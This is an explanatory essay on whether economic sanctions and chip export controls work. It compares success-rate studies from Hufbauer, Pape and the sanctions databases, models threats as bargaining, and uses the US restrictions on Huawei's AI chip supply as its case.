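# Do economic sanctions and chip restrictions work? The evidence on coercion and the case of Huawei

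## What sanctions and chip export controls are meant to do

An economic sanction is a restriction on economic dealings that one or more governments impose on a country, firm or person for a political purpose. The government imposing it is the sender, and the government or firm subject to it is the target. Governments mostly levy tariffs to protect their own industries or raise revenue, whereas sanctions put politics ahead of economics. As Iacoviello (2025) explains in *International Economic Sanctions*, the sender wants to change, deter or punish a foreign actor's behaviour. Athens restricted trade with its neighbour Megara as early as 432 BCE, shortly before the Peloponnesian War. Modern senders freeze assets, refuse visas, cut banks off from payment systems, ban arms sales or stop trade in particular goods.

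An export control forbids selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Some writers distinguish export controls from sanctions, but *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts export controls and tariffs as sanctions whenever a government uses them to put political pressure on a target. This broader definition suits the American measures against the Chinese company Huawei, which most press reports call "sanctions" although they are legally export controls.

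### Coercion and denial

Governments restrict trade for two different purposes. One is coercion, which means using the threat or pain of a restriction to make the target change its policy. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes how this works. The sender demands that the target stop or reverse something and backs the demand with a credible threat. The sanction then makes imports more expensive, cuts export earnings or blocks finance, until holding out harms the target more than giving in. Iran is the usual example. The United Nations imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme in 2006, and in 2011 and 2012 the United States and the European Union targeted its oil exports and its access to the international financial system. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit the programme in exchange for relief.

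The other purpose is denial, which means withholding goods or knowledge so that the target cannot build a capability even if it wants to. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners ran a committee known as CoCom, which tried to keep cutting-edge military technology out of the Warsaw Pact countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes a breach that undid some of that work. In 1987 American analysts found Soviet submarines with more sophisticated propellers than any the country had produced before, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. An investigation established that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machinery.

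Sanctions and export controls meant to coerce succeed if the target changes its policy, while those meant to deny a capability succeed if the target gets it later, gets less of it or pays more for it than it otherwise would have. Blanchard (2024), in *A Sanctions Guidebook for Policymakers*, written after nearly two years as chief economist of the US State Department, draws much the same distinction and argues that officials should choose a measure of success for each aim before they act. The ban on selling Russia the chips that go into precision missiles is meant to make the war more expensive and harder to fight, so the fact that Russia went on fighting does not show that the ban failed. Blanchard would judge it by the cost and quality of Russian weapons, with the price and quantity of imported parts as an earlier sign.

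The distinction between coercion and denial affects how to read almost all the evidence. Coercion works through economic damage, since a target that suffers none has no reason to change its behavior. Under denial, the damage is closer to a by-product. A company might lose half its sales and still build the chip the controls were meant to block, or grow richer every year without managing to build it.

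A target gives in to a coercive sanction only if it believes that doing so will bring relief. Iacoviello points out that hardly anyone expects the restrictions on China's access to advanced chipmaking to end, whatever Beijing does. That would be a serious flaw in a coercive sanction. A government that imposes a denial measure demands nothing of the target, so it doesn't need to promise relief, but the target still has a strong incentive to evade the measure.

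Denial is also harder to measure. Observers can see whether a government has changed its policy, though it is harder to tell why. Measuring the effect of denial requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the restriction, which nobody can observe. Suppose a Chinese firm launches an advanced chip in 2023. The launch doesn't show whether the firm would have released the same chip in 2020 with free access to foreign suppliers, in which case the restriction delayed it by three years, or would have needed until 2023 anyway, in which case the restriction caused no delay.

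### How common sanctions have become

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 200 sanction programmes in force in 2013 and about 600 in 2023. It uses the Global Sanctions Data Base (2025), which covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. The United States accounts for almost half of the active cases in most years, and in 2023 it had sanctions against 113 countries. The European Union is next, with about a tenth of the cases. The share of country pairs with a sanction between them was roughly 4% until around 1990 and had risen to about 12% by 2023.

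Some type of sanction affected roughly 27% of world trade in goods from 2020 to 2023, the highest share on record. Not all of this trade was blocked, because about four in five sanction regimes consist only of measures such as financial restrictions, travel bans and arms embargoes, which do not restrict ordinary trade. Trade sanctions affected 12.1% of world trade. That figure probably overstates their reach, because the database has no detail by product, so a ban on a few goods can cause all trade between two countries to be counted as affected. Complete trade bans covered 3% of country pairs in the early 1990s but have covered less than 0.1% since 2003.

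The database also sorts cases by the sender's declared objective. Its nine categories include defending human rights (the most common), ending a war and destabilising a regime. Keeping a technology from a rival has no category of its own and would presumably fall under "other". So the big statistical studies, including those that find sanctions achieve their stated aim in about a third of cases, are mostly about coercion. Evidence on denial has to come from individual cases, and Huawei, under American restrictions since 2019, is a large one.

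### How an AI chip comes into being

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. AI chips specialise in doing enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, as training and running an AI model requires. Developers need many of these chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 of them, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The amount of calculation available for such work is called compute.

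To design a chip, engineers decide what it should do, describe its logic and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical blueprint. For a leading AI chip, this takes a year or longer. They draw the blueprint for one process node, a generation of chip manufacturing such as 7 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips. The factory supplies the technical data designers need for its process, so a designer that loses its factory usually has to rework the design as well.

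Most chip designers own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Huawei's most important foundry today is SMIC, in mainland China.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 30 centimetres across, and builds up the circuits layer by layer. Each layer is printed with light, a process called lithography. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a kind of stencil, which leaves a pattern of gaps in the coating. Etching then removes the material under the gaps. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which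 can draw finer features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls have kept them out of China.

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a defect at any of them can ruin a chip. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it affects both how many chips a foundry can sell and how much each one costs to make. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips, the foundry gets 48 working chips at a yield of 80% and 24 at 40%. The wafer costs the same to process either way, so each working chip costs twice as much at the lower yield.

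The working chips still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. A manufacturer joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The finished packages go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into the racks of a data centre, where thousands of chips work on one task.

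A shortage at any of these steps limits total output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck for the big American designers was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory, which made up about two-thirds of their component spending by the end of 2025. Several of the steps are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers can perform them and replacing those suppliers is slow. These chokepoints make chips a tempting target for export controls.

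### What Huawei is

Huawei, based in Shenzhen in southern China, started in 1987 as a small reseller of imported telephone switches. *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (Gallagher, 2022), a report for the US Congress, describes it as probably the largest of the four major makers of telecom network equipment, ahead of Nokia, Ericsson and its Chinese rival ZTE. Huawei's *Company Facts* lists 213,000 employees and operations in more than 170 countries and regions. The company says current employees and retired beneficiaries own all of it, with the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holding about 0.59%.

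Huawei runs several businesses. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, it took in 880.9 billion yuan (about $126 billion) in 2025, including 375 billion from network and computing infrastructure and 344.5 billion from phones and other consumer devices. Technology for carmakers added 45 billion and was growing fast. Huawei also has a cloud business, which rents out computing power.

All of these businesses depend on chips. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs processors for its devices and network equipment, and the company has its own family of AI chips, called Ascend. Like Nvidia, Huawei relied on TSMC to make the advanced chips it designed, until American rules cut it off. Ascend chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, measured by number of chips rather than computing power. A restriction could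 wreck the phone business without affecting the base station business, or do the reverse, so there is no single answer to whether restrictions worked on Huawei.

### What American officials said they wanted

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence. Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to prevent foreign-owned entities from using American technology in ways that might undermine national security or foreign policy (Department of Commerce, 2019). The stated ground was narrower, an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking American sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), also covers 68 foreign affiliates, on the reasoning that Huawei would otherwise use them to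 get around the listing. Neither text gives slowing China's progress in AI as a reason or names anything Huawei could do to get off the list. The published case reads like denial justified by law enforcement, whatever officials privately intended.

The aims in 2022 were much wider. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set aside the old premise that the United States need only stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He said it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports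 that the Bureau tied the new rules to Sullivan's phrase at a briefing on 13 October.

The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is worded more guardedly. Its stated aim is to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, to make them, and to develop AI and supercomputers for uses that harm American interests. The uses it lists include designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speeding up military decisions, and mass surveillance. In the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez also spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

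These two standards can lead to different conclusions. A chip shortage at a civilian AI laboratory in Beijing is a success by Sullivan's standard but at best a side effect by the rule's. The Bureau accepted that side effect because China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to tell who will use what. Both standards are matters of degree (the rule's verb is "limit"), so a working AI chip from Huawei does not by itself show that the controls failed. Blanchard recommends setting measures of success in advance, but neither Sullivan's speech nor the Bureau's announcement gave a figure or a date to judge the controls by.

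### From the rule to the AI model

American export rules are meant to weaken Chinese AI models through a series of steps, and the effect can shrink at each one. First, a supplier that Huawei depended on has to stop selling. Huawei then looks for a substitute, which could be a Chinese producer, a stockpile, a foreign seller outside the rule's reach, or a smuggler. The substitute may provide fewer, worse or more expensive chips, and their number and quality depend on yields and memory supplies. The loss then has to reduce China's total compute, but Huawei is only one of several sources. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips alone made up roughly a third of that total by the end of 2025. Finally, the shortage of compute has to make Chinese models less capable, but developers who are short of chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one.

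## How often sanctions reach their stated aim

The estimate that sanctions work about a third of the time depends on which episodes researchers count, how they judge each outcome, and whether they think the sanctions contributed much to it. Different choices led two studies of largely the same episodes to success rates of 34% and 6%.

Researchers must use judgement even in choosing which episodes to count. In May 1998 Turkey suspended a $145 million arms purchase from France because the French National Assembly had recognised the Armenian genocide. The political scientist Bruce Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, finds no definitive answer to whether so limited a step counts as a sanctions case. Researchers could also count the American embargo on Cuba as one case or several, because over the decades Washington's main aim has shifted from compensation for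 seized property to bringing down Fidel Castro, and later to stopping Cuba's military ventures in Africa.

Senders also tend to pursue several goals at once and achieve some of them. Even when a target gives way completely, the sanctions may have contributed little, because governments often use them alongside diplomacy, covert action or troops. Jentleson warns against crediting sanctions with a result that something else produced. He also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing them when they worked as intended but the rest of the strategy failed, or when better-designed sanctions would have succeeded. He considers this second mistake the bigger problem.

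### The one-in-three figure

The best-known success rate comes from a project that two former US Treasury officials, Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, started in 1982, when the conventional wisdom was that sanctions never work. Their 1990 edition, written with Kimberly Ann Elliott, covered 115 episodes since 1914. They judged 40 of these successful and reported a rate of 34%, which is 41 out of 120 because five episodes appear twice in their tally. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) extended the list to 174 episodes up to 2000 in the third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They split some of these by target or phase, which gave 204 observations, and the rate was again 34%.

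*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each episode two scores from 1 to 4. The first is for the outcome, from 1 if the sender failed to 4 if it got all or most of what it wanted. The second is for the contribution of the sanctions, from 1 if they did harm to 4 if they were decisive. The book multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. An episode therefore needs at least a 3 on both, because a 2 and a 4 give only 8.

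South Africa gets a 4 for the end of apartheid and a 3 for the sanctions' contribution, so it scores 12 (4 × 3). Haiti also gets a 4 for the outcome, because its military ruler, Raoul Cédras, left power, but only a 1 for contribution. The sanctions had driven desperate migrants towards the United States, and military pressure removed him. Although the United States got what it wanted, Haiti therefore scores 4 and counts as a failure of sanctions.

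A score of 9 means only that the sender got part of what it wanted and that sanctions helped. If we ignore the second mark and count every case in which the sender achieved at least part of its aim, the rate rises from 34% to 54%. So in about one case in five, the sender got at least some of what it wanted, but Hufbauer and colleagues gave the sanctions too little credit to call them a success.

The authors assign the marks themselves, drawing on earlier scholars' accounts of each episode, and they admit that this involves a good deal of subjective judgement. Jentleson calls the evidence behind the marks exceedingly limited, unsystematic and mostly second-hand. This matters because lowering either mark by one point turns a case with two 3s from a success into a failure.

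The overall rate stayed the same between the two editions, but the rates for particular goals changed a lot.

| Sender's goal | Successes, 1990 edition | Successes, 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 of 51 (33%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
| Regime change (2007: also democratisation) | 11 of 21 (52%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
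| Impairing military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Other major policy change | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| All goals | 41 of 120 (34%) | 70 of 204 (34%) |

The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* found that sanctions worked most often when they aimed to topple a government, while the 2007 edition found that they worked most often when the demand was small, such as the release of a political prisoner. New cases account for part of the change, but the 2007 edition also revised old evaluations and widened the regime change category. The number of cases with modest goals fell even though the whole list grew by more than half, so some of them must have moved to other categories. It makes sense that small demands succeed more often, but these revisions make the reported success rate of 51% for such demands much less reliable.

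The category closest to denial is "impairing military potential". It includes the blockades of both world wars, the CoCom controls on the Soviet bloc, and American measures against countries seeking nuclear weapons. The 1990 edition lists only two successes in this category, both of them the wartime blockades. The 2007 edition lists nine, a success rate of 31%, but in seven of them (78%) the sender also used covert action, a show of force or outright military force, compared with 35% of the failures. The 31% rate is therefore a poor guide to what a peacetime ban on chip sales can do.

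### Pape's recount

The 34% figure soon entered the debate over whether to go to war with Iraq. In December 1990, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force them out, though it might take a year or two. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reviewed each of the 40 claimed successes and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions beforehand, and no other explanation was more credible.

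Force had settled 18 of the 35 cases he rejected. In six of them, one side won a war. Indian troops conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in September 1948, and British forces retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. In seven more, the target yielded to a military threat or to imminent defeat. Greece backed down in 1925 after the League of Nations rejected sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration. In the last five, the target government fell in a coup with foreign backing. Plotters killed South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, after American officials had told the generals leading the coup that the United States would not oppose them.

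Some of these rulings are less convincing than others. Britain and France faced both American economic pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat when they gave up their attempt to seize the Suez Canal in 1956. Pape attributes their retreat to the nuclear threat, citing evidence from the time that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, mainly feared a general nuclear war. This fear may explain Eden's decision, but it doesn't show that the economic pressure was irrelevant.

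Pape found no meaningful concession in eight cases. When the United States pressed President Nasser of Egypt to tone down his anti-American speeches, he did so briefly and then made harsher ones. India had already decided on the farm policies that the United States demanded in 1965. Pape even regards the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 as a success for Iran. To free its embassy staff, the United States had to lift its sanctions, freeze the deposed shah's assets and bar American firms from making claims against Iran.

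Six cases were commercial disputes. Four concerned compensation for property that a government had seized, one the price of Chilean copper, and one the volume of trade between Finland and the Soviet Union. Hufbauer's team had meant to exclude ordinary commercial disputes but kept the four seizure cases because it saw wider political conflicts behind them. Pape replies that in all four the country imposing sanctions wanted only compensation.

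He left three cases undecided. In the first, the United States threatened to withhold Marshall Plan aid from the Netherlands while the Dutch were losing their war against Indonesian insurgents, and either the threat or the military losses would probably have been enough. In the second, South Africa both blockaded and raided Lesotho. In the third, Japan and the European Community promised Canada not to pass on its uranium, but nothing suggests that they had ever passed any on.

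The five cases he accepted offer only weak support for sanctions. Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, the Soviet Union released six Britons accused of spying, and El Salvador agreed to keep three murderers of American citizens in prison. South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Nepal, which had bought anti-aircraft guns from China, agreed to consult India on defence.

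Pape also removes 30 of the 115 cases: ten in which economic disruption was part of a war, 15 trade disputes or strategic embargoes, and five duplicates. That leaves 85 valid cases and a success rate of 6%, or 9% if the three undecided cases count as successes. His figure of "less than 5 percent" elsewhere in the article seems to be five successes out of the original 115 cases.

Pape rechecked the claimed successes but not the claimed failures. He could therefore find cases where the original study gave sanctions too much credit, but not cases where it gave them too little, which is the mistake that worries Jentleson more. His tests also don't let sanctions share credit with other causes. The white minority government of Rhodesia was under sanctions from 1965 and held out until a guerrilla war wore it down in the late 1970s. Pape attributes the whole result to the guerrillas, but sanctions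 would deserve part of the credit if they made the war harder for the government to pay for.

In the eight cases that Pape accepted as successes or left undecided, the target gave way after 14 months on average, while sanctions in the cases decided by force had run for 30 months. Some supporters of sanctions argue that senders turn to force too early. Pape's figures suggest this was not the main problem, although eight cases are too few to settle the question.

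The 6% figure does not cover denial, because Pape excluded it from his list. He uses "sanctions" only for coercion and "strategic embargo" for withholding particular goods to prevent or delay a rival's military improvements. The second term fits the chip restrictions on Huawei well. Pape also separates the two aims when he judges the British blockade of Germany in the First World War. He counts it as a success in weakening the German war effort but a failure in coercion, because the hunger and hardship did not make Germans force their government to surrender.

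### What counts as success

Elliott replied that Pape had mistaken the purpose of the study, which was to find out whether and how sanctions had contributed to an outcome, not to show that they had caused it. Pape (1998) stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Elliott is right about the scoring. A contribution score of 3 leaves plenty of room for other causes, and the 2007 edition says that sanctions need not have determined the outcome for a case to count as a success. But this qualification is often left out. In the preface to that edition, the institute's director, Fred Bergsten, writes that sanctions "succeeded in achieving foreign policy objectives in about a third of the cases". A member of Congress who heard a similar figure in 1990 could easily have taken it as the chance that sanctions would get Iraq out of Kuwait without a war. Pape's stricter count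 comes closer to measuring that chance.

Another political scientist, David Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, thinks that a government cannot decide what to do from either rate, because it also needs to know what its other options are and what each would cost. Pape concludes from a success rate below 5% that sanctions are not a reliable alternative to military force, but he does not ask how often force succeeds or at what cost. Baldwin cites estimates that states which start wars win between 40% and 72% of the time, but he distrusts those figures too, because they mostly leave out the costs of winning.

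For example, suppose a government values a concession at 100. War would have a 60% chance of obtaining it and cost 70, for an expected loss of 10. Sanctions would have only a 10% chance but cost 4, for an expected gain of 6. Sanctions are therefore the better choice, even though they would fail nine times out of ten. If they cost 15 instead, doing nothing would be better than either.

Baldwin also wants to give sanctions more credit when the task is hard, and to count the harm they do to a target that refuses to comply. Pape objects to counting that harm because, he argues, if hurting the target is enough, sanctions can never fail and nobody can test whether they work. Baldwin replies that an attempt can fail and still burden the target. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a bullet fails to kill an enemy who has had to buy an expensive bulletproof vest.

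Pape has the stronger argument on coercion. A sender that demanded a policy change and only made its target poorer did not get that change, even if it has other reasons to be pleased. When the aim is denial, delay and added expense for the target do count toward success, because they are part of the aim.

### What governments announce when they lift sanctions

The Hufbauer list ends in 2000, and the main source for later decades is the Global Sanctions Data Base. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth release, which has 1,547 cases. A case can be as small as one official document, such as an American executive order, or a set of press reports about a sanction. The number of cases depends heavily on how hard the compilers search. The first release had 729 cases, and the second added 306 from before 2016 that the first had missed. The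 compilers also warn that twice as many cases do not mean twice as much economic impact.

For each objective the sender declared, the compilers record the result as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure, or still in force. They base these verdicts on public documents and announcements from the sending countries. They do not separately record how much the sanctions contributed to the outcome.

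That makes the verdicts more generous than Pape's and probably Hufbauer's. A government that lifts sanctions would rather announce that they worked than admit defeat. Baldwin notes that politicians often understate their aims so that they can claim victory later. Felbermayr and colleagues also advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years, because the sender's aims may have changed.

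Success varies with the objective. Sanctions meant to prevent a war do better than those meant to end one, and attempts to destabilise a regime often fail. Among the objectives unrelated to security, changing a specific policy, which is the clearest form of coercion, has the highest failure rate. It was an objective in 305 cases. The totals for the nine objectives add up to far more than the 1,547 cases because a sender can declare several objectives for one case.

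In 455 cases, the sender imposed sanctions to defend human rights. About 40% of these sanctions are still in force, and another 40% or so ended in total or partial success. About 15% ended in failure and 5% in a settlement.

The success rate is 40% (182 of 455 cases) if sanctions still in force count as failures, and 67% if only the 273 cases that have ended are included. Adding settlements to the successes raises the second figure to 75%. The same records therefore support both "most human rights sanctions fail to achieve their aim" and "two out of three succeed".

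The 67% success rate for finished human rights cases is probably too high. Senders lift sanctions when they get what they want and often keep them when they don't, so the hardest cases tend to stay open. The American embargo on Cuba, for example, has been in place since the 1960s. But many open cases are just new. About 95% of all sanctions from the 2020s remain in force, whatever their objective. The final success rate for human rights cases could be anywhere from 40%, if every open case fails, to 80%, if every one succeeds.

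### Which figure answers which question

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How often did senders get at least part of what they wanted, for any reason? | 54% | Hufbauer and colleagues, cases from 1914 to 2000 |
| How often did they get it with substantial help from sanctions? | 34% | Hufbauer and colleagues, same cases |
| How often did sanctions win a political concession that nothing else explains better? | 6% | Pape, cases from 1914 to 1990 |
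| What share of all human rights sanctions has ended in declared success? | about 40% | Felbermayr and colleagues, cases from 1950 to 2023 |
| What share of the human rights sanctions that have ended did so in declared success? | about 67% | Calculated from the same figures |

The 6% is more relevant to a government that hopes to avoid a war by imposing sanctions, though Pape's tests are strict, and the 34% is more relevant to one that plans to add sanctions to a wider campaign. The human rights figures mainly reflect how senders describe their own results. None of the five figures is an estimate of the chance that restrictions on Huawei will work.

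All these rates also depend on which disputes researchers count. Yalcin and colleagues do not record threats, so they do not count it as a success when a government gives in before the sender imposes sanctions.

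## When a target gives in, and why threats often do better than penalties

In 1991 the United States withheld guarantees for $10 billion in loans to Israel and demanded a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused and lost the election of June 1992. Two months later his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze in return for the guarantees. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) points out that few people think of this as a sanctions case. If many targets give in this early, the success rates for imposed sanctions understate what governments gain from being able to impose them.

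### The choice between conceding and holding out

Researchers usually treat a sanctions dispute as a bargain in which each side guesses what the other will do. Suppose the target thinks sanctions will follow with probability p and would do damage D, and that it values the disputed policy at V. If it is prepared to hold out to the end, it should concede only when

p × D > V

If sanctions would do damage of 50 and the policy is worth 20 to the target, the target concedes when it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 40%. If the policy is worth 60, the target holds out even when it is certain that sanctions will come. Iraq lost about half its national product under the sanctions that followed its invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that senders often misjudge how much the target values its policy,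 and therefore design sanctions that hurt the target too little to make it concede.

The inequality assumes that the target avoids the damage by conceding. If there is a chance s that sanctions will come or stay after a concession, the target gains less by conceding, and the condition becomes (p − s) × D > V. If s equals p, the left side is zero and no amount of damage will produce a concession.

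A target can also hold out at first and give in once sanctions arrive. Holding out is worth trying because the sender rarely knows how much the target can bear. T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers modeled this as a game in 1999, and *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) describes it in full. The game has two kinds of target, one that would give in under sanctions and one that would not, and the sender cannot tell them apart.

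### A hundred invented disputes

Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets, each of which values the disputed policy at 10. Fifty-five are vulnerable because lasting sanctions would cost each of them 20, though a short spell that ends when the target gives in would cost only 5. The other 45 are tough because even lasting sanctions would cost each of them only 8, less than the policy is worth. The sender values each concession at 7. Imposing sanctions costs the sender 2 if the target stands firm and 1 if it gives in.

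Tough targets always hold out, and a vulnerable one may bluff by doing the same. If the sender then drops the matter, the vulnerable target keeps a policy worth 10. If the sender imposes sanctions, the target loses 5 and gives in. Bluffing and conceding are equally good for it when the sender sanctions two-thirds of the targets that hold out, since 1/3 × 10 equals 2/3 × 5. (In general the share is V / (V + c), where V is the value of the policy and c is the loss from a short spell of sanctions.) Every vulnerable target would bluff if the sender imposed sanctions less often, and none would if it imposed them more often.

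The sender gains 6 by imposing sanctions on a bluffer and loses 2 by imposing them on a tough target, so it breaks even when a quarter of the targets that hold out are bluffing. With 45 tough targets, that means 15 bluffers, and the other 40 vulnerable targets concede straight away.

| What happens | Disputes | Concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in to the threat | 40 | 40 |
| Target holds out and the sender drops the matter | 20 | 0 |
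| Target holds out and the sender imposes sanctions | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Anyone who studied only the 40 imposed sanctions would find that they worked a quarter of the time. But the policy of threatening sanctions, and sometimes imposing them, worked in half of all disputes. The gap is a selection effect, which arises when the cases we observe differ systematically from those we don't. Most of the targets that would yield did so before sanctions were imposed, and 30 of the 40 that were sanctioned were tough.

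The sender can't get the 40 easy concessions without also imposing some sanctions that fail. If it never imposed sanctions, targets could safely ignore its threats, and none would concede. Felbermayr and colleagues use this argument to explain why governments keep imposing sanctions that usually fail, since even failed sanctions make the next threat believable.

Selection can also hide why sanctions work. Suppose threats backed by the United Nations are so frightening that most targets yield at once. The few that don't will be unusually stubborn, and a study that covers only imposed sanctions may conclude that UN backing makes no difference.

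Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, looked for this distortion in American sanctions since 1945. He estimated two equations together, one for whether the United States had sanctions on a country in a given year and one for whether they succeeded. The unmeasured influences on the two outcomes had a correlation of −0.85, meaning that those that made Washington more likely to impose sanctions also tended to make the sanctions fail. Correcting for this roughly halved the estimated effect of economic damage on success. However, Nooruddin had no data on threats, and his comparison group included countries with which the United States had no dispute, so his result fits the bargaining model but does not test it directly.

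### What the records of threats show

If the model is right, most successful coercion should end with a threat the sender never has to carry out. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) tested this on sanctions with economic or regulatory goals and found strong support. The result may not apply to security disputes, where V is likely to be higher.

A broader source is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) database. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a version with 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened them in 567. The claim that sanctions work in more than half of cases once threats are counted comes from this project and depends on two choices.

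| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| Target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| Sender does better than the target, in the coders' view | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Only one of the six percentages is above half. It includes settlements as successes, although the sender usually gives something up in them too, and excludes the 388 cases that were still open or whose outcome the compilers couldn't determine. As with human rights sanctions, the open cases are probably the harder ones.

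Threats also raise the overall success rate less than in the invented example. Counting settlements as successes, 314 of the 845 imposed sanctions (37%) succeeded. Including the cases that never went beyond a threat raises the rate only to 41%. The 262 successes at the threat stage are 45% of all successes, while the model predicts a majority.

One reason is that the database includes sanctions with no recorded threat before them. Morgan and Kobayashi left those out and followed 625 disputes that began with a threat, counting only full or partial concessions as successes. The target gave in to the threat in 134 of them (21%). Of the remaining 491, the sender imposed sanctions in 285 and dropped the matter in 206. The target conceded after sanctions in 93 of the 285 cases (33%). In total, senders won concessions in 227 of the 625 disputes (36%).

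By this count, a single threat is less likely to work than an imposed sanction. But threats produced 59% of the concessions, as Drezner would expect. They do better mainly because they spare both sides the much larger cost of sanctions. Senders got the other 41% by imposing sanctions 285 times, and 192 of those attempts failed.

The figures may still miss the most effective threats. A government thinking about testing a nuclear weapon can expect sanctions without anyone announcing them, and if it drops the idea for that reason, no database will record a success. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. The cases in TIES are tilted towards smaller disputes, and 48% are purely about trade. Another 71 are threats by the United States against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court and would not exempt Americans from prosecution, with each country counted as a separate case.

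### Which conditions go with success

*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) compared three explanations for why threats work. The target may fear the economic damage. It may know the sender well enough to tell that the threat is serious. Or it may reason that an elected leader will lose face with voters if they don't carry out a public threat.

Expected damage was rated minor, major or severe by the TIES coders, based on news coverage at the time. Across 280 threats, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. A threat with a one-in-four chance of working at minor damage would have about a two-in-three chance at major damage. The other two explanations were measured by how closely alliances linked the two countries and how democratic the sender was. Neither measure had a clear effect on whether threats succeeded.

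The 280 cases leave out every threat that the sender carried out, which are the ones that most clearly failed. When Walentek and colleagues added them, expected damage helped imposed sanctions about as much as it helped threats. Expected damage therefore explains why coercion works better in some disputes than in others, but not why threats would do better than penalties. Alliances and democracy were more useful for explaining that difference. Threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries were close allies or the sender was a democracy, as one would expect if targets in those disputes can tell which threats are serious.

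Studies of this kind often contradict one another. Some find that allies are more likely to give in, others less likely, and others find no difference. The result can depend on which other factors a researcher includes in the regression. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) therefore took 18 factors that earlier studies had proposed and ran a regression for every combination of them. That made 262,143 regressions, with each factor appearing in 131,072. A factor counted as robust if it pointed in the same direction and was statistically significant (at the 10% level) whatever else was in the regression.

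Their data came from an earlier version of TIES and covered 842 cases between 1971 and 2000, with negotiated settlements counted as successes. They repeated the analysis for 510 imposed sanctions and for 664 threats. Only two factors were linked to success in all three analyses. Senders did better when the economic cost to the target was major or severe, and when they acted through an international institution.

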